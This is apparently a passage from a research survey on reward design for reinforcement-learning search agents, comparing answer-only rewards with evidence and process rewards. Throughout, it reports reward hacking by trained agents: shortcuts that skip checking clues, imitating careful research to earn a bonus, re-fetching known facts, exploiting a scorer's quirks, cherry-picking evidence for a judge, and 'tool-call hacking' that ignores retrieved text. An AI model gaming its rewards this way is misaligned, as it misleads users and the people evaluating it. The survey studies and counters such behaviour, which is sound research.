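| Model and training method | Without retrieval bonus | With retrieval bonus |
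|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

The bonus helped in one comparison out of four, by 0.3 points, and larger bonuses did more harm. Jin, Yoon and colleagues suggest that the answer reward already teaches the agent to write good queries, since successful searches lead to right answers. They add that matching a string may have kept the agent from learning search strategies it would otherwise have learned.

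This is good evidence against their particular bonus, but much weaker evidence against rewarding evidence-seeking in general. The bonus applies only to wrong answers, so it doesn't reward A's research any more than B's guess. Any mention of the Corran Bridge is enough to earn it, so D's useless searches would probably qualify as easily as C's good ones.

More refined step rewards have also shown little or no advantage over the answer reward on questions of this kind. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared several methods on five question sets with the same 8-billion-parameter model. Search-R1, which rewards only the answer, averaged 49.5% exact match, while GiGPO, which compares steps taken from the same state, averaged 47.2%. IGPO, which rewards each turn for raising the probability of the right answer, averaged 49.1% and used 3.0 searches per question, compared with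 1.7 for Search-R1. With a different tool-call format, IGPO scored slightly higher than Search-R1, 42.9% to 42.4%.

### Shortcuts on long questions

The results look different when a question describes its answer through a long chain of clues. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained agents on such questions and compared a reward for the answer alone with one that also scored the evidence.

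One of the training questions asks which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The clues lead to the road through a hospital charity, a hospital, a city, the city's buses, a bus terminal and a highway. The agent trained only on answers worked from the last few clues. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul as the city, which was in fact Kingston, Ontario. It then correctly answered the St. Lawrence Parks Commission without naming the city in its response, so a reward based only on the answer gives this attempt full marks.

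Zhang and colleagues' alternative, which they call citation-aware rubric rewards, treats each clue as something to check. Before training, a language model splits the question into single factual statements, with placeholders for the people, places and things that the agent has to identify. After each attempt, a judge model and a program score the final response:

1. The judge looks for an explicit name for each placeholder. A statement fails if any of its placeholders remains unnamed.
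2. The program collects what the agent saw of the pages it cites, up to 20 pages. The judge then decides whether this text fully supports each remaining statement.
3. The program links statements that share a named entity and follows the links outward from the answer. A statement that it can't reach from the answer doesn't count, so the agent gains nothing by proving facts about unrelated things.

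The rubric reward is the share of statements that pass all three checks. The training method, C-GRPO, combines it with the answer reward:

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{answer}}\,\hat{R}_{\text{rubric}}$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{rubric}}$ is the attempt's rubric reward divided by the highest in its group, and $\alpha$ is 0.3, so a right answer earns between 0.7 and 1. A wrong answer earns 0, no matter how good its evidence is. This is a trust gate whose anchor, the reward that the others depend on, is the reward for a right answer.

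On the bridge question, A names and cites both dates and earns 1, while B cites nothing and earns 0.7. C and D earn 0. The advantages are about +1.31 for A, +0.63 for B and −0.97 for both C and D. Training now favors A over B, but it still reinforces B's guess and treats C's searches like D's. The effect is larger in a group where every answer is right. If two attempts resemble A and two resemble B, the first two get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whereas rewarding only the answer would give all four an advantage of 0.

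Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 832 successful attempts by a stronger model, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions. During reinforcement learning, any attempt that exceeded 64,000 tokens scored 0. Below is the larger model's accuracy in per cent, first with a 64,000-token limit and then with a 128,000-token limit. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, consist of web questions with many conditions.

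| Test | Fine-tuning only | Then answer reward (GRPO) | Then answer and rubric rewards (C-GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 12.2 / 20.5 | 16.0 / 18.9 | 17.9 / 24.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 15.8 / 24.7 | 24.1 / 26.1 | 26.0 / 33.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 43.0 / 54.3 | 51.3 / 52.0 | 55.3 / 57.7 |
| GAIA | 46.0 / 50.8 | 51.1 / 51.1 | 53.7 / 56.3 |

With 64,000 tokens, the answer reward raised the average over the four tests from 29.3% to 35.6%. With 128,000 tokens, the model trained with the answer reward averaged 37.0%, slightly below the 37.6% it scored without reinforcement learning, while C-GRPO reached 43.0%. The smaller model showed the same pattern at 128,000 tokens, with 30.3% after fine-tuning alone, 28.7% with the answer reward and 36.6% with C-GRPO.

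The agents' behaviour during training suggests why. Tool calls fell at first under both rewards as the agents learned to stay within the limit. Calls then rose slightly before falling again under the answer reward, but kept rising under C-GRPO. On a set of BrowseComp questions, the larger model cited 3.8 pages per answer before reinforcement learning, 3.5 after training on answers and 4.3 after C-GRPO. Out of about ten statements, on average 4.5 passed all three checks before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training on answers and 5.2 after C-GRPO.

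C-GRPO's improvement on its own rubric is unsurprising. The decline under the answer reward is more informative, because that reward didn't penalise citations or checks. A token limit alone can cause such a decline. Suppose using only the last few clues gives the right answer 85% of the time, and checking the other clues would raise this to 95%, but one in six thorough attempts runs out of tokens before answering. Thorough attempts then earn 0.79 on average and shortcuts earn 0.85, so training favours shortcuts. If the developer later doubled the limit, checking would be worthwhile, but the agent would already have learned not to do it.

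One BrowseComp question shows how that can lead to a wrong answer. It asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped with research for a novel. After 37 rounds, the answer-trained agent still hadn't identified the spy, but it settled on David Ignatius, a well-known American journalist who writes spy novels, and answered "American". The C-GRPO agent took 54 rounds to trace the Soviet spy Nadezhda Ulanovskaya and the Australian correspondent she helped. But even this agent cited a source that didn't fully match one of the clues. The question said that her husband had blown his cover to a group of foreign officers, while the source described a former acquaintance.

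The rubric's details mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues removed the third check, the smaller model's average fell from 36.6% to 31.9%. When they gave rubric rewards to wrong answers as well as correct ones, the average fell to 27.1%, lower than with no rubric. GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole attempt, so rewarding C's evidence would also reinforce its wrong answer.

The answer reward did help somewhat with broader research. On a test of long research reports, it raised the larger model's score from 37.5 to 39.3, compared with 42.0 for C-GRPO.

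### Is exact match the problem?

Some failures of answer rewards may come from the way they score answers and not from their neglect of evidence. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with only 0.8 billion parameters on questions that need two to four linked facts. They used GRPO with three rewards:

- exact match
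- token F1, which gives partial credit for words that overlap with the accepted answer
- token F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any response in the right format

They trained three times with each reward and tested every version on seven question sets. Within the first 180 training steps, the best versions averaged 27.1% exact match with the exact-match reward, 30.5% with token F1, and 30.7% with token F1 and the minimum. The untrained model scored 9.2%. The exact-match reward did worst in all three runs, even though the tests also measured exact match.

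Jayadas and colleagues suspect that equal rewards within groups are the cause. A small model rarely gives an exactly right answer, so all five attempts in a group often score 0, whereas partial credit makes their scores differ. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't record how much rewards varied within groups. They did find that the exact-match agent often failed to finish. On questions that needed several facts, it gave no answer in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the other two agents. Among finished attempts with two searches, it was the most accurate of the three.

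The ranking is fairly uncertain. If the rewards made no difference, exact match would come last in all three runs about 4% of the time, and some reward would come last in all three about 11% of the time. In the one run that continued for a full pass through the data, exact match recovered to 31.8%, ahead of token F1 with the minimum. Jayadas and colleagues also point to *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), which found instead that plain token F1 did worse than exact match in models with at least 3 billion parameters, because the agent stopped giving answers. Token F1 did better only after the researchers added a penalty.

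All three rewards depend only on the final response, so this result counts against exact match but doesn't by itself favour process rewards. Partial credit can also reward wrong answers. On the bridge question, "Alder Bridge" earns half a point because it shares one of two words with the correct answer, "Corran Bridge".

The study also makes the evidence from tool calls harder to interpret. In the full-length run with plain token F1, the agent's tool calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per question while its accuracy rose to 35.2%. Fewer calls can simply mean less waste. The case in *Chaining the Evidence* is stronger because citations and supported statements also fell, and extra tokens no longer helped much.

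### Learning from good searches that ended in wrong answers

If good searching has value apart from the answer, an agent should be able to learn from attempts that search well but answer wrongly. C. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) tested this in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*. They had language models compare 500 pairs of attempts in which a strong model succeeded and a weak one failed. Four behaviours stood out in the successes: checking information across sources, weighing the authority of sources, changing strategy in response to results, and correcting earlier mistakes.

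They then fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on attempts by the strong model that showed all four behaviours, and followed this with ordinary reinforcement learning on answers. One version was fine-tuned only on attempts that ended in right answers and another only on attempts that ended in wrong ones, with about 20,000 steps each. Before reinforcement learning, the first version averaged 11.3% on three web-research tests and the second 9.3%. Afterwards they were level, at 23.6% and 23.5%.

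Both did better than a model fine-tuned on right answers regardless of behaviour (20.0%) and one trained with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first (13.9%). So demonstrations of careful searching were more useful than demonstrations of right answers, even when every careful search had failed. Part of the advantage may come from length, since the careful but failed attempts averaged 7.6 steps and the attempts with right answers averaged only 3.9. The fine-tuned models also explored more during reinforcement learning, so the answer reward had more varied behaviour to reinforce.

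Rewarding only answers did not produce these behaviours. In the model without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on answers cut the share of attempts in which the agent weighed sources' authority from 18.1% to 9.8%, and the share in which it corrected mistakes from 39.7% to 11.2%. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong then rewarded the behaviours directly, with a bonus of 0.1 for each one that appeared in an attempt. The agent corrected mistakes in 86.5% of attempts and checked across sources in 67.3%, but its accuracy on GAIA was 7.8%, compared with 16.3% for the answer reward alone. Their main comparison gives 11.7% for the same kind of training, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They concluded that the agent had learned to imitate careful research to get the bonus.

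Their results therefore support teaching good searching by example *before* reinforcement learning more than they support rewarding it during training.

### When the answer is enough

These studies disagree partly because some questions are easier to guess than others. The agent that Jin, Yoon and colleagues trained with random passages still answered 24.1% of questions correctly, compared with 43.0% for the agent with the best search engine. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, it scored 49.4% against 63.8%, so memory and luck were enough for more than three quarters of the better agent's score. On MuSiQue, whose questions link several facts, it scored 5.8% against 19.6%. Rewarding only the answer therefore gives an agent much more reason to search on questions like MuSiQue's than on trivia, where it can score well without giving the user anything to check.

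Agents in the Search-R1 experiments needed about two searches per question, and skipping one usually meant missing a fact that the answer depended on. But when a question has ten clues, an agent can find an answer without checking several of them, even though checking them can be the only way to notice that the answer is wrong. Agents also answer long questions correctly less often, so there are more groups of attempts in which every attempt fails. *ARBOR* (2026), which proposes a process reward for search agents, describes groups with identical answer rewards as a major bottleneck in training them. An answer reward also doesn't directly penalise an agent for answering too early or ignoring evidence it has retrieved if the answer happens to be right.

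Whether an added reward helps depends on how closely it tracks useful evidence. An agent can easily produce a matching string or appear to have a good habit without making progress on the question. *OASES* (2026) instead rewards each stage of a search for how much it improves the expected outcome. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, adding this reward improved results at every weight tested, with both a 7-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model. So a process reward can help even on fairly short questions.

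Which part of the attempt receives the credit also matters. EG-GRPO, which rewards each newly supported claim, improved accuracy even though it gives credit inside failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they rewarded evidence in failed attempts. One likely reason is that EG-GRPO credits the turns that found the evidence, while Zhang and colleagues' variant credited the whole attempt, including the wrong answer.

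There are still few direct comparisons on the questions where answer rewards look weakest. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* notes that two earlier methods for rewarding search steps had not been tested on BrowseComp-style questions, which can take dozens of searches and page visits.

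## How can a search step or a piece of evidence be scored?

To score evidence, a designer needs something to compare it with. If the designer already knows which pages or facts settle the question, a program can compare the evidence with those. Otherwise, the designer can use a program that applies the rules of the task, a model that tests whether a text supports a claim, or a language model as a judge. These scores measure different things, so a high score on one may not predict the others well.

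### Four properties of evidence

There are at least four things to ask about the pages an agent finds for the bridge question:

- Relevance is whether a page bears on the question. A page on the history of the Corran Bridge does, while a page on how to paint steel bridges doesn't.
- Reliability is whether the source is likely to be right. A county engineer's records are probably more reliable than a travel blog.
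- Support is whether the text backs the particular claim that the agent makes.
- Sufficiency is whether all the evidence together settles the answer.

In attempt C, both pages were relevant, and together they were sufficient. But the Corran page didn't support the claim that the bridge opened in 1946, because that was the year engineers rebuilt it. The Alder page supported the date it gave but was insufficient without the Corran page. A blog with the wrong year fully supports any claim the agent copies from it, including the wrong year.

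### Comparison with known evidence

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained agents to check factual claims. The agent searches up to three times, then labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and lists its evidence. The training data already contains the evidence that annotators chose for each claim, so a program can compare the two lists:

$$R_{\text{evidence}} = \frac{|P \cap K|}{|P \cup K|}$$

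Here $P$ is the evidence the agent listed and $K$ is the known evidence. The score is 1 only if the lists are identical. Missing a known item or adding an irrelevant one lowers the score.

The right label earns 2 points, but the program multiplies them by a validity weight. The weight is 1 if the agent listed all the known evidence, 0.5 if it listed more than half, and 0 otherwise. (Claims that truly lack enough information always get a weight of 1.) Correct formatting earns another point. Suppose we turn the bridge question into the claim that the Corran Bridge opened first, and C lists both of its pages:

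| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Reward without validity weight | Advantage without validity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +1.63 | 4 | +1.34 |
| B | 1 | −0.82 | 3 | +0.45 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | −0.82 | 1 | −1.34 |

With the weight, training discourages B's lucky guess as strongly as D's padding, and neither encourages nor discourages C. Without the weight, B scores higher than C, even though C still earns a full point for its evidence.

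When He and colleagues removed the validity weight during training but kept the evidence reward, the share of answers that covered all the known evidence fell sharply after about sixty steps. They concluded that the agent had found a shortcut, such as checking one part of a claim and guessing the rest. Coverage later recovered somewhat but stayed below that of the agent trained with the weight. They report this sharp fall only for a Qwen model, but a Llama model also gave fewer correct and fully evidenced answers without the weight.

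With the full reward, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave both the right label and evidence for 49.1% of claims in FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, up from 19.0% before training. Nearly all of this gain came from claims that need evidence. On SciFACT, a set of scientific claims, the same measure rose from 22.8% to 38.8%, but more than half of that gain came from claims that lack enough information, for which the test doesn't require the full evidence. The SciFACT gain is therefore a weaker measure of improvement in finding evidence than it seems.

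When this method errs, it usually rejects good evidence that isn't on the list. An agent that found one engineering history with both opening dates would have settled the question, but it would have scored 0 for evidence and lost both points for its label. He and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only training claims for which GPT-4o, given the necessary text, chose exactly the annotated label and evidence. About 70% of the claims passed. For the rest, GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed even on this small selection of text, and the open web has many more pages that could serve as evidence.

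### Paying for each fact once

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this ambiguity in *Clearing the FoG* by having the agent query a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts in a fixed form such as "Corran Bridge, opened, 1928". They build each training question backwards from such facts. A language model starts with a simple question and replaces a name in it with a smaller question whose answer is that name. A database query then confirms that the collected facts produce the answer.

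The agent's reward at turn *t* is the share of needed facts that it retrieves for the first time:

$$r_t = \frac{\text{needed facts first retrieved at turn } t}{\text{all needed facts}}$$

In A, the searches that return the Alder and Corran dates each earn 0.5, and a repeated search would earn nothing. This resembles the reward in EG-GRPO, except that A uses a program to match the facts exactly instead of a language model to judge whether a passage supports them.

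Sun and colleagues tested three ways of paying the same reward on GTSQA, a set of questions that comes with its supporting facts:

| When the agent earns the reward | Accuracy | Needed facts found | Queries that retrieved a needed fact again |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the attempt | 46.7% | 54.3% | 11.8% |
| Every time it retrieves a needed fact | 47.0% | 52.2% | 29.4% |
| The first time it retrieves a needed fact | 50.5% | 58.6% | 8.6% |

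Rewarding the agent for every match taught it to ask for facts it already had, and it found fewer of the facts it needed. This is a small, clear case of reward hacking, and fixing it required no extra resources. With no evidence reward, the agent found 51.4% of the needed facts and answered 47.0% of questions correctly.

Many existing questions come without a list of the facts needed to answer them. A language model verified the lists created for one test that lacked them, and human annotators agreed with the model on 93.0% of the 200 lists they audited.

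Coverage has two weaknesses as a score. It counts the facts that the database returned, whether or not the agent used them, so C would earn full marks despite misreading a date. It also doesn't penalize irrelevant facts, so a broad query that returns both dates among hundreds of other facts earns as much as two precise queries.

### Scoring evidence with only the correct answer

A designer who knows the answer but not the evidence can ask how much a passage helps another model predict that answer. Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, do this for agents that read very long texts. The agent keeps a short list of passages and can add one, drop one, or link two by explaining how they fit together. A second model, which training doesn't change, reads the question and the list and assigns a probability to the correct answer. The value of a list *E* is

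$$V(E) = \frac{\ell(\varnothing) - \ell(E)}{\ell(\varnothing)}$$

where $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer's tokens and $\varnothing$ is an empty list. A list that makes the correct answer certain has a value of 1, and a misleading list has a negative value.

Suppose the second model gives "Corran" a probability of 0.5 with no pages, 0.5 with either page alone, and 0.95 with both. Either page alone then has a value of 0, and the pair has a value of 0.93. If the reward were just the change in value, the agent would get no reward for the first page, although it needs both. Gao and Marttinen therefore add a second term, which measures how much the value of the final list would fall without the page. They weight the immediate change at 0.6 and the second term at 0.4, so the agent gets about 0.37 for the first page and 0.93 for the second (ignoring a cap on single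 changes).

The reward for dropping a passage is simply the change in value. Say the agent had also kept an article about the ceremony that reopened the Corran Bridge in 1946, and this lowered the probability of "Corran" from 0.95 to 0.70. Dropping it would earn 0.44. The reward for linking two passages *i* and *j* in the final list *F* is

$$V(F) - V(F \setminus i) - V(F \setminus j) + V(F \setminus \{i,j\})$$

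or 0 if this is negative. It is positive when the passages are worth more together than separately, as the two bridge pages are.

Gao and Marttinen compared this method with a reward for overlap with the known evidence. On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 38.8% after training on answers alone, 40.1% with the overlap reward added, and 43.5% with the rewards for adding, dropping and linking. The overlap reward led the model to find more of the needed passages, but the model also kept many misleading ones. The model also kept more misleading passages when Gao and Marttinen removed the dropping reward from their method.

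This score is close to the information-gain rewards for single turns and shares their main weakness. A passage can make the correct answer more likely without being good evidence for it. For example, a page that calls the Corran Bridge "the oldest in the county" with no dates or sources might score very well. The second model may also assign the correct answer a high probability without the evidence, so useful evidence barely changes its prediction. To limit the effect of the model's prior knowledge, Gao and Marttinen tried scoring the correct answer only against similar wrong ones, which raised the LongBench result slightly, to 44.1%.

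### A program that checks each step

For some tasks, a program can work out which action is best at any moment. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, used such programs to train a 4-billion-parameter model on three puzzles. An action earns

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the program ranks it among the best} \\ 0 & \text{if it is legal but not among the best} \\ -1 & \text{if it is illegal or unreadable} \end{cases}$$

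Minesweeper is the puzzle most like a search for evidence. Each revealed square shows how many mines touch it, and the player must infer which hidden squares are safe. The program calculates the probability of a mine under each square from the visible numbers alone. If no hidden square is certain to be safe or certain to hold a mine, choosing the one least likely to hold a mine earns +1, even if it hits one. The reward therefore distinguishes a sound decision from a lucky result, which the answer reward can't do for A and B.

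After this training, the model won 32.6% of Minesweeper games, compared with 4.2% when Yuan and colleagues rewarded only wins. On Sudoku, the success rates were 80.6% and 29.0%. The comparison didn't control for total computation. The Minesweeper program itself won only 78.6% of games, because some boards can't be solved without guessing.

The method depends heavily on the program being right. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Yuan and colleagues randomly swapped the 0 and +1 rewards for 20% of legal moves. Success fell from 28.4% to 14.6%, not far above the 12.2% from rewarding wins alone. Success was 16.8% when they swapped 40%, so the harm didn't grow steadily with the error rate.

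Programs can check narrow things, such as whether a search request is valid or whether a quotation appears word for word on the cited page, but nobody has a program that can calculate the best next web search. For the bridge question, that would require knowing which pages contain the dates, so the designer would again need a list of known evidence.

Yuan and colleagues also tried a stronger language model in place of the program, on simulated customer-service tasks. The stronger model proposed actions at each point, and the agent earned credit for matching them. On unseen retail tasks, the agent's average success rate was 55.3%, compared with 43.4% when it learned only from outcomes. In telecoms, a field absent from training, its average was 22.5%, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model, but the share of tasks it solved on every one of three tries was lower (4.4% against 7.0%). This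 method typically errs by giving no credit for a good action that the stronger model didn't propose.

### Testing whether a source supports a claim

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates how likely the first is to imply the second, contradict it, or do neither. It can score how well one text supports another without a list of known evidence. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) used one in *EvidenceRL* to train models that diagnose heart conditions from hospital records and answer legal exam questions.

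A full patient record is too long for the entailment model, and a relevant sentence can get lost in it. Their method, focus-then-verify, therefore checks one section at a time:

1. The program joins the patient's main complaint and recent history to one other section of the record, such as an imaging report, or to one retrieved document.
2. The entailment model compares this text with the reasoning behind the diagnosis. The score is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, so it lies between −1 and +1.
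3. After checking every section, the program keeps the score furthest from zero, with its sign.

The program rescales this score to between 0 and 1 and gives it twice the weight of a correct diagnosis. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and accuracy, measured by F1, rose from 37.0 to 54.5. Training on correctness and formatting alone gave a slightly higher F1 of 57.5 but much lower average support, 56.4 compared with 77.0 on a scale of −100 to +100.

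A policy trained against an entailment model might learn to exploit that model's quirks. To test this, Tamo and colleagues rescored the results with a different model. All five models they trained still improved, but by less. The largest gain in correct and supported diagnoses was 29.8 percentage points under the original scorer, while gains under the second ranged from 1.0 to 16.0 points. The researchers suggest that the second scorer did worse with medical text because it had no medical training. That is plausible, but the same gap would appear if the policy had partly learned the first scorer's quirks, and this test can't separate the two explanations. They also report 98.0% precision, against a language-model judge, for the program that checks whether a diagnosis is correct, but this doesn't measure how well the entailment scores agree with a doctor's reading.

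Keeping only the most extreme score can hide conflicting evidence. If one section supports a diagnosis at +0.9 and another contradicts it at −0.8, the result is +0.9. Checking one source at a time should catch C's mistake, since the Corran page contradicts an opening date of 1946. But it can miss support that is spread across sources. Neither bridge page alone implies that the Corran Bridge opened first, so A's correct conclusion could score near zero unless the program checked each date as a separate claim.

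### Language-model judges and trained reward models

A language model can judge things that no simple comparison captures. The cross-source grounding score of Zhao and colleagues, who found that search assistants often cite several copies of one source, consists of six questions that a judge answers in order:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant page that exists?
2. Do at least two of the cited sources support it?
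3. Do those sources trace back to at least two independent originals?
4. If the sources conflict, does the answer acknowledge this?
5. Does the answer summarise agreement without overstating it or, in a conflict, say which source holds which view?
6. In a conflict, does the answer weigh the sources' authority, dates and internal consistency?

The label is the number of the first question the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all, and the reward is (label − 1)/6. If the sources agree, the judge skips the sixth question.

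This score rewards corroboration, while several others discourage it. A second independent page that confirms the Alder date would help here, but it would earn nothing under Sun and colleagues' method because the agent already has that fact. Gao and Marttinen's method might even reduce the credit for the first page, since the final list would lose little without it. The result can also depend heavily on what the judge counts as a claim. Attempt A cites two independent pages for its conclusion, but only one for each date. It may pass the first three questions if the judge treats the conclusion as the main claim, but it fails the second if the judge treats each date as a claim.

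To train and test a judge, Zhao and colleagues took real questions and retrieved pages, rewrote the answers to produce each kind of failure, and added documents where necessary. Strong language models labelled the examples, and human experts decided which to keep. After training, a 4-billion-parameter reward model gave exactly the right label to 83.9% of the 1,160 test examples, up from 38.3%. This figure is hard to compare with ordinary agreement between a judge and a person because the experts removed 332 examples where they disagreed with the models' labels, which made the test easier, and 226 that almost every system gets right, which made it harder.

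The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with this reward alone. They fixed the search results in advance, so the policy could change only how it wrote its answer. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as a separate judge, the mean label on 512 questions rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labelled 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

Much of this gain came from citing sources at all. The number of answers without a valid citation fell from 186 to 20. The policy also improved on the harder questions, but far less than the mean label suggests. Among answers that passed the first two questions, the share with independent sources rose from 57% to 65%. Among those that also passed the third, the share that didn't overlook a conflict rose from 61% to 65%.

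The scale can also help detect reward hacking. If all the support in the search results derives from one original source, no honest answer can score above 3. A higher score means that the judge made a mistake or that the policy learned to present copies as independent sources.

### Judging single tool calls

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, score each search instead of the final answer. A strong model, DeepSeek-R1, reads a whole attempt and asks two yes-or-no questions about each call. Did it make real progress towards completing the task, and did the agent use the tool properly? The score is

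$$s = s_{\text{necessity}} \times s_{\text{quality}}$$

so a call earns 1 only if both answers are yes. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 attempts labelled in this way, then used its scores as rewards. They checked it mainly by having it choose among several finished attempts, where it picked right answers more often than a majority vote did. Its labels come from DeepSeek-R1, so this doesn't show how often a person would agree with them.

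With a 7-billion-parameter policy, adding the tool-call reward to GRPO raised average accuracy on seven question-answering tests from 46.9% to 48.6%. Both parts of the score, quality and necessity, mattered. Rewarding only quality led to too many calls and the lowest accuracy, while rewarding only necessity reduced the number of calls but probably made each one less useful.

The first version of this reward also taught agents to make fewer tool calls. It compared all the calls in a group with one another. If third searches tend to score lower than first searches, this gives most third searches a negative advantage, which the agent can avoid by stopping after two. Ma and colleagues fixed this by comparing first calls only with first calls, second calls only with second calls, and so on. Average accuracy was 42.5% with this change and 41.2% without it.

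Judging a search by its result can also penalize a sensible attempt that finds nothing. If A's second search was reasonable but returned nothing useful, it would probably score 0 because it made no progress. The Minesweeper program, by contrast, would give full credit to a well-chosen but unlucky guess.

A language-model judge can also score reasoning too highly because it sounds good. Sun and colleagues replaced their reward for finding needed facts with a language model's score for the reasoning process. On GTSQA, the agent then found 53.4% of the needed facts, only two points more than with no evidence reward and about five fewer than with the fact-based reward. When a list of the needed facts is available, comparing against it seems to work better than asking a judge and to take less compute.

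### Evidence that the agent selects for a judge

A designer can make the agent prove its own success. SmartSnap (2025), a training method for agents that operate phone apps, has the agent choose a few screenshots as proof that it completed a task. A language-model judge sees only those screenshots and decides whether they are convincing. This gives the judge much less to read than the full record would, and the designer doesn't need a list of known evidence.

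On the bridge question, A could submit the two passages with the opening dates, while B would have nothing to submit. But an agent could choose its evidence selectively. C might submit only the words "Corran Bridge" and "1946", and a judge who never saw the rest of the sentence could accept them. An agent could also leave out a page that contradicts its answer, much as Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT might cherry-pick references. Selective evidence is less of a risk in phone tasks, because the final state of the app usually shows whether the agent did what the user asked.

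### The properties that scores leave out

The table shows which properties each method scores directly. "Partly" means that the method measures a stand-in or covers only some cases.

| Method | Relevance | Reliability | Support | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with known evidence (He and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Coverage of needed facts (Sun and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
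| Probability of the correct answer (Gao and Marttinen) | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Program that ranks actions (Yuan and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
| Entailment (Tamo and colleagues) | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Cross-source judge (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Tool-call reward model (Ma and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent-selected proof (SmartSnap) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

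Methods that compare evidence with a known list measure sufficiency well, but they don't test whether the agent's answer follows from what it found. An agent that retrieved both bridge pages, ignored them and guessed correctly would score the same as A. Tests that alter the evidence can detect this. Without a known list, sufficiency is much harder to measure, so designers use substitutes such as a minimum of two sources or a judge's opinion.

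These methods leave out reliability more often than any other property. Most treat their source material as reliable, whether it is Wikipedia, a database or a patient's record. Tamo and colleagues say that their reward doesn't verify whether the evidence is correct, so errors in a source can pass into well-supported answers.

Even with the cross-source judge, a source's authority affects the score only when sources conflict. Suppose two amateur history sites independently misdate the opening of the Corran Bridge to 1938, and the agent finds no other date for it. An answer that names the Alder Bridge and cites independent sources for both bridges' dates could get the top label, 7, and still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues recognise that their score measures agreement with the retrieved pages, not truth, and recommend using it alongside a check of the answer.

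## How can a reward tell evidence that was used from evidence that was only cited?

The agent in attempt A on the bridge question could have settled on the Corran Bridge before its first search and still have found and cited both pages. To tell such an agent from one that used the pages, a program can change the evidence and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. If the Corran page had given 1938 instead of 1928, an agent that relied on it would have answered "Alder", while one that had already settled on its answer would still have answered "Corran".

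### Tool-call hacking

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines tool-call hacking as a form of reward hacking in which an agent earns high reward for well-formed tool calls and right answers even though its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. The paper describes two signs of this. The agent comes to rely on one or a few tools whatever the question, and its reasoning or answer stays the same when the meaning of the retrieved text changes.

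The first sign appeared when DeepResearcher, an existing method that rewards only correct format and right answers, was used to train an agent with a wider set of retrieval tools. The agent sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. This is weaker evidence than the second sign would be, because an agent that only searches could still read the results carefully, and the short extracts in search results may be enough for simple factual questions.

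It is harder to tell whether an agent used a retrieved page than whether it used the output of code it ran. When an agent runs a program to multiply two long numbers, the output usually goes straight into the answer, and a failure shows up as an error message or a wrong value. A retrieved page affects the answer only through the agent's reading and reasoning, and the record doesn't show whether it did. The model may also know the fact already, whereas it rarely knows the product of two long numbers.

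### How Proof-of-Use scores an attempt

In Proof-of-Use, every item that a tool returns has an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must begin its reasoning by stating "yes" or "no" on whether the results were helpful. If "yes", it must also cite the identifiers of the helpful items. The reward has three parts.

The citation check gives a step +1 if the markers are well formed, the cited identifiers exist, and the agent cites something after "yes" and nothing after "no". Otherwise the step gets −1. The program averages these scores over the attempt. The citation check doesn't test whether the cited items are relevant.

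The swap test changes the retrieved text at one randomly chosen step and measures how the verdict responds:

$$R_{\text{swap}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the agent's verdict was "yes"} \\ q' - q & \text{if it was "no"} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the probability of "yes" given the real results and $q'$ is the probability given the altered ones. After a "yes", the program replaces the text of the cited items with text on an unrelated topic. After a "no", it replaces one item with a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant but that may be false. If A's probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the program replaces the Corran page with a bread recipe, A earns 0.7.

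The third part mixes support and correctness:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa(\tau - \bar{c})}}$$

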